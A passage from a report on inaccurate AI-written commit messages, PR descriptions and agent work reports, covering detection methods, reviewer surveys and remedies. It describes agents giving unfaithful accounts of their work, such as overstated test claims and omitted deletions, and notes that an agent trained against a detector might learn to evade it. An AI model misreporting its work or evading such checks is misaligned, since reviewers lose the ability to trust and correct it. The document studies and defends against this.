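Liu and colleagues tested detection on errors that models had made on their own, using their hand-labelled commit messages from three small models. They calculated 26 measures for each message, rather than asking a model to judge it, and tested whether these could separate hallucinations from other messages. Two measures compare the message with the developer's own, and three measure its similarity to the diff. Most of the rest concern what happens inside a model as it processes the message.

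**Model confidence** is based on the probability a model assigns to each word it writes, out of all the possible next words. If a model writing "Remove the retry" gave "retry" a probability of 0.9, it was confident, but if it gave "retry" 0.2 and several other words were close behind, it was not. Averaging over the message gives one score. The idea is that models tend to be less confident when they make things up.

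**Source attribution** measures how much each word of the message depends on each part of the diff. For an input token x_i and an output token y_t, the researchers calculated

A(i,t) = x_i × ∂y_t/∂x_i

The second factor is the gradient, which indicates how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. For each word in the message, they took the highest value over all input tokens, then averaged those values over the message. They also scored changed and unchanged lines separately. If a message about the shop's diff depended mostly on the unchanged line `def fetch_orders():`, the model may have overlooked the actual change.

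The researchers evaluated each measure by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen message with a hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen message without one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

On commit messages, the best single measure, the similarity between the message and the diff, reached only 61.7%. Contrary to what the researchers expected, hallucinations apparently tended to be more similar to the code. A false message that repeats names from the diff would have this effect. Hallucinations also tended to get higher raw confidence scores from Llama, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

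A combination of several measures reached 75.3%. Leaving out the two measures that require a developer's message made almost no difference, so a tool could calculate such a score for a new commit. In the combined model, messages that depended less on the changed lines were more likely to be hallucinations.

Still, with a score of 75.3%, the detector rates an accurate message as more suspect than a false one about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy was 77.8%, but at least three-quarters of the messages contained no hallucination, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about as often. The researchers also fitted the combination of measures to the same labelled messages it was meant to separate, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Users of many commercial models also can't get the internal values that these measures require.

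### Newer models on natural errors

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 to check 143 AI-written code review comments at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators had found that 32 of the comments (22%) contained at least one claim that the diff didn't support. In an example from the paper, a comment warned of a database attack although the diff had nothing to do with database queries.

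Gemini 3 did best when the prompt told it to argue that the comment was supported, argue that it wasn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and then decide. Precision and recall were both 0.85. A direct question came second, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.81, and cost about $0.009 per comment. As in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, more elaborate prompts didn't reliably help, and both models did worse with worked examples or a list of steps than with the direct question.

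These scores may be less impressive than they look. A recall of 0.85 isn't possible with 32 unsupported comments, because catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88, so the published figures are probably averages that include the comments the models correctly accepted. If Tantithamthavorn and colleagues weighted each class by its size, their recall is the share of verdicts that were right. Accepting every comment would then have scored 0.78, which is higher than GPT-5.1's best recall of 0.74.

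Review comments also differ from commit messages because they criticize a change instead of summarizing it. There seems to be no published test of current models on naturally occurring errors in commit messages.

### Checking a report against the session log

Checking claims about an agent's work requires more than the diff. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which takes the agent's full report, the conversation before it, and records of the commands the agent ran and their output. It compares each checkable claim with those records and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. It is designed to look for the kinds of error in the researchers' catalogue, such as presenting a passing test as proof that a whole feature works.

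They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector caught the false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", which the plain request missed, but it could also be too strict. One agent reported that the command `npm install` had created the file `package-lock.json`. The annotators accepted this claim because the command normally creates that file, the file hadn't existed before, and the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there.

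FaithDetector's alarms would also be less reliable if unfaithful claims were rarer than in this test, where they made up about a fifth of the total. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, about 44% of its alarms would be correct, which is still far better than the result for commit messages. But a report usually contains several claims. If each true claim has an independent 2.2% chance of raising a false alarm, a fully accurate report with six claims has a 13% chance of raising at least one.

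The results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the test covered only claims that the annotators had listed and could settle from the records. Yang and colleagues also caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend using the detector to help reviewers, and warn that an agent trained to pass such a detector might learn to evade it.

A reviewer can use this kind of tool only with access to the session records, which may be private.

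### What a simple script can catch

A script can detect some mismatches without a language model. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a wrong file name is by definition the name of a file that the commit didn't change, so a script could catch every one by comparing the message with the list of changed files. The six models caught an average of 73%. A script could also catch every wrong function name by searching the diff for each function the message names. The models caught 61% of these. The two types make up only 3% of the benchmark's corruptions.

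Several such checks are easy to automate:

| Check | Example of what it catches | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diff empty? | An abandoned PR that describes planned work | Says nothing about any other PR |
| Does the diff contain the kind of file mentioned? | "Add tests for slow responses", with no test file changed | "All tests pass" may look like a claim about new tests |
| Does each named file or function appear in the diff? | A message that credits the wrong function | A true message may mention unchanged code |
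| Does the text contain a placeholder? | "[WIP]" on a PR that is ready for review | The author may have finished the work and left the marker |
| Is the description very short for the size of the change? | "Update files" for 2,000 changed lines | Renaming a variable everywhere needs only one line |

A slightly more elaborate script could compare numbers. If a description reads "from 60 to 30", the 60 should be on a removed line and the 30 on an added one. In the shop's diff they are the other way round, so the script would catch a reversed description that would probably pass under Gong and colleagues' score.

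These checks miss many mismatches, but they can raise few false alarms. In Gong and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, their rule-based score caught just over half of the misaligned PRs and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the others. If 2% of descriptions were misaligned, about 44% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 8.5% for the average language model in Zhang and colleagues' test. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the two tests used different texts and different errors, and Gong and colleagues tuned their score on the same PRs they tested it on. Even so, it makes sense to run the scripts on every change and use the language model only where a missed error would be serious.

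On the shop's diff, the scripts would catch the reversed description and the false claim about added tests. They would probably miss the description that omits the retry, because it names no wrong file and is a reasonable length for a small change. A language model might catch that omission, since the deletion is in the diff. Both would probably miss the claim about mobile users.

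## What happens when people follow a codebase mainly through its descriptions?

People who follow a codebase mainly through its descriptions will probably understand most changes correctly, but they will also pick up some false beliefs that the text gives them no reason to doubt. If a project merges 500 pull requests (PRs) a month and 2% of the descriptions don't match the code, about ten a month will be misleading. Nobody seems to have measured how many people work this way. Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written PRs than with human ones, but records of their reviews give little support for that.

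### What reviewers say

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written PRs. At first sight, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they need more evidence before approving an AI-written PR.

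| | Human-written PRs | AI-written PRs |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often convinces them to approve** | | |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation (for AI-written PRs, this included the description) | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **If part of a change remains uncertain** | | |
| Block it until someone resolves the question | 19.4% | 43.9% |

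Respondents also ranked eight review activities by time spent. Working out a change's intent from its description ranked first for human-written PRs and fourth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about the code, checking tests and inspecting the surrounding code. A ranking can't show whether respondents spend fewer minutes on the description, but they clearly don't see themselves as relying on it.

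Descriptions still help decide whether a PR gets any attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the same 239 people, reports that 56.9% want a clear description or statement of intent before they start on an AI-written PR. The most common reason for putting one off was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 64.9% (by coincidence, the same figure as for lower trust). A PR is therefore more likely to get attention if its description sounds specific, whether or not the description is true.

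The survey in the companion paper also covered refactorings described as not changing the program's behavior. If the automated tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and was worded differently.

A larger survey at one software company suggests less caution. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and ran a survey that 2,590 people answered at least in part. Of those asked, 35% said that at least half the time, their reviews are less thorough than they would like. 47% said this happens more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happens less often.

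Of the 996 respondents who described how they use AI in reviews, 79% use it to understand PRs, for example by asking for a summary. Interviewees did this more when a PR was large or the code was unfamiliar, which is also when they would be least likely to notice omissions in a summary.

Newman and colleagues' survey also suggests that descriptions have improved. Only 20% said that descriptions lack needed context more often than before, while 47% said less often. Yet interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out why a change was made. Both could be true, since some interviewees thought more PRs now have a description, and one that omits the reason is still better than none.

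### What reviewers do

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs from January to July 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approvals of human PRs in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

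Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with people inspecting less after many uneventful reviews. They acknowledge that the agents may also have improved. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, because comments mostly record objections, and a reviewer who reads every line will also approve more and comment less when the code is better.

Most agent-written PRs from that period had no recorded review, but the same projects treated human PRs similarly. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that, in projects with both kinds of PR, a person reviewed 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments on the agent-written PRs were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the human PRs.

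Some reviewers have deliberately stopped reading most of the code. At the fintech startup in *Who Approved This?*, one engineer leaves line-by-line reading to agents and automated tests, and focuses on deciding what to approve or block. The engineer still checks some of the agents' findings, and discovered that a test that had passed in the automated run failed in three of five local runs. But the engineer approved two PRs on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both PRs were merged without the fix.

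In a survey by Sonar, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they review it before committing, according to ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*. Sonar sells code-review tools, so it benefits from an alarming result. Still, it is easy to believe that people who distrust code in general approve individual changes anyway, especially when they have a long queue of them to review.

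None of these records show whether a reviewer studied the diff or read only the description before approving a PR.

### Ten misleading descriptions a month

The 2% rate in the opening example is at the low end of rough estimates for clear mismatches in agent-written PRs. If the rate were 5%, 25 of the 500 descriptions would be misleading.

Suppose someone on the team picks 50 of the month's PRs at random and reads each diff in full. If each description has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad description is

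1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

On average, the reader finds one of the ten and leaves the other nine in place, so this is less useful as a filter than it sounds, though more useful as a warning. The time estimates below assume 13 minutes per diff, roughly what reviewers in an earlier experiment took for 100 changed lines.

| Diffs read | Time | Chance of finding at least one at a 2% rate | At a 5% rate | Average number found at a 2% rate |
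|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 18% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 11 hours | 64% | 92% | 1 |
| 150 | 33 hours | 95% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every mismatch. If the reader notices only half, the 64% falls to about 40%.

If a month's sample contains no wrong descriptions, as many as 29 of the 500 descriptions could still plausibly be wrong. After six such months, with 300 diffs checked in total, an error rate above 1% would be unlikely, provided the project and its tools had stayed much the same.

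### Why nobody notices an omission

If the online shop's developer mentions only the longer timeout, even a very careful reader can't tell from the description whether the developer also removed the retry.

A colleague may discover a false claim about new tests by trying to run them. But if a description mentions only the timeout and omits the removal of a retry, its readers have no reason to check for the retry. The omission might surface much later, when customers complain about failed orders or somebody submits a PR to restore the retry.

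Sometimes the writer of a description doesn't know what it leaves out either. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realized this only after merging the change. A description could have listed every edit and still omitted this consequence.

Such gaps accumulate because readers carry their picture of the code from month to month. Ten misleading descriptions a month add up to 120 a year, although some will stop mattering as the team replaces the code. Someone who regularly reads diffs may come across the code again and correct an old mistake, but someone who reads only descriptions will keep believing in the retry until they read something else about it.

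Reading code also teaches people things that no single description covers. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, while 38% disagreed.

### What practitioners recommend

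Practitioners disagree about what a description should contain, partly because they make different assumptions about who will read the diff.

Willison (2026), in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*, considers agents' descriptions accurate and comprehensive but too long to read. Willison, a programmer and blogger who has agents open most of his PRs, now starts each one with a short introduction and hides the agent's full text behind a clickable heading. He sometimes takes a sentence from the agent's text as the introduction, but only if he thinks it deserves the reader's time. He bases his view of the descriptions' accuracy on his own projects, where he directed the work and can spot many errors. His view is also compatible with a 2% error rate, or only one bad description in 50.

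*Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, a September 2026 post from the company behind the popular Laravel web framework, argues that developers should write the description themselves even when an agent wrote the code, because writing forces them to understand the change. The post warns against "Claude confidence", in which a developer adopts an agent's certainty without understanding its work.

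The post includes an invented example of an agent-written description, for a change that stops users from deleting a workspace with active deployments. The description calls the change "fully backward compatible". That looks false, because a program that used to delete such workspaces would now get an error. The post's author finds nothing particularly wrong with the description but would check that claim while reviewing the code. The advice to keep descriptions short depends on this habit, because a reader who never opens the diff gets less information from a shorter description.

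Other developers expect people to read less code and want evidence in place of prose. In *Bring Receipts*, Grebenyuk (2026) asks agents to reproduce a bug before fixing it, then attach before-and-after screenshots and tests that fail without the fix. Grebenyuk always reads the description and the evidence but skips the code for low-risk changes. In *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, Richard (2026) provides screenshots for a page, real output for a bug and repeated measurements for a speedup. Each PR also opens with a line stating what Richard contributed and whether he has reviewed it.

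In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes replacing human approval with automated checks by agents, while people write specifications and step in when the stakes are high. Newman and colleagues quote one company's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, that require human review of every pull request.

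### Which remedy addresses which error

There seems to be no experiment that counts the errors each of these practices prevents. The table shows what each could do in principle.

| Remedy | False claim | Omission | Unsupported reason | False work report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written introduction | If the author reads the diff | If the author reads the diff | Yes, if the author knows the reason | Only if the author checked the work |
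| Attached evidence | For claims about behavior | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the evidence is genuine |
| Smaller changes | Easier to spot | Easier to spot | No | No |
| Random reading of diffs | In the sample | In the sample | No | No |

**Human-written introductions** are the best remedy for invented reasons, because the person who asked for the change usually knows why. They are less reliable for omissions. If a developer asks an agent for a longer timeout and the agent also deletes a retry, the developer's introduction will mention the deletion only if they have read the diff. We can't assume they have, since 49% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said authors are now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often.

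**Attached evidence** works well for claims about what the program does. Richard's PR for a website assistant included the assistant's answers to the same question before and after a fix. They confirmed the fix and exposed a second bug. A written claim that the assistant now worked would have hidden that bug. But evidence covers only what somebody thought to test. A screenshot of the shop's order page would look the same with or without the retry, and a test with a slow server would pass. Only a test where the first request is lost would reveal the difference.

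The agent usually produces the evidence too, so *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) recommends separating what an agent claims from what its recorded tool output shows, and stating whether each check is part of the project or a script the agent wrote. Session records may also help reviewers find faults in the code. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Fan (2026) gave AI reviewers these records in four forms, and the reviewers found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems than they did with the diff alone.

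Grebenyuk points out that evidence also can't show what else a change touched. His agents rate the risk of each PR, and a script that reads the diff can raise the rating but never lower it. The script checks whether the diff changes critical areas, shared code, existing tests or more than a handful of files. The shop's diff wouldn't trigger most of these rules, because it changes a few lines in one file. Unless the team had listed orders as a critical area, the agent's "Low risk, only the timeout changes" would stand, and nobody would read the code.

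**Smaller changes** leave less for a description to omit and make the diff easier to glance at. A PR for only the shop's timeout and retry, without the renamed variable, would show the deletion within a few lines. About 18% of the respondents in Newman and colleagues' study had seen their team block PRs over a certain size or complexity, and 11% put this among the two most helpful practices. More respondents chose asking authors to review their own work first (27%) or explain their intent (26%), but those practices were also more common. Splitting changes also gives people who rely on descriptions more of them to read.

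A team can also give readers an overview that doesn't depend on the agent's description. *Rasoi* (2026) tested diagrams of how an agent's edit had changed a codebase's structure. Some participants used them to confirm that the agent had stayed within its task, and others noticed unexpected side effects. But such a diagram might not show a change inside one function, such as a deleted retry.

**Random reading** is the only one of the four that estimates how often descriptions mislead, including by omission. A team that already reads its high-risk changes could draw the whole sample from the PRs it would otherwise merge unread. The reader should open the diff before the description, which could influence what they notice. The diff isn't enough to check the reasons a description gives or the work it reports, so for a few of the sampled PRs the reader would also need to ask the author or open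 the session log.
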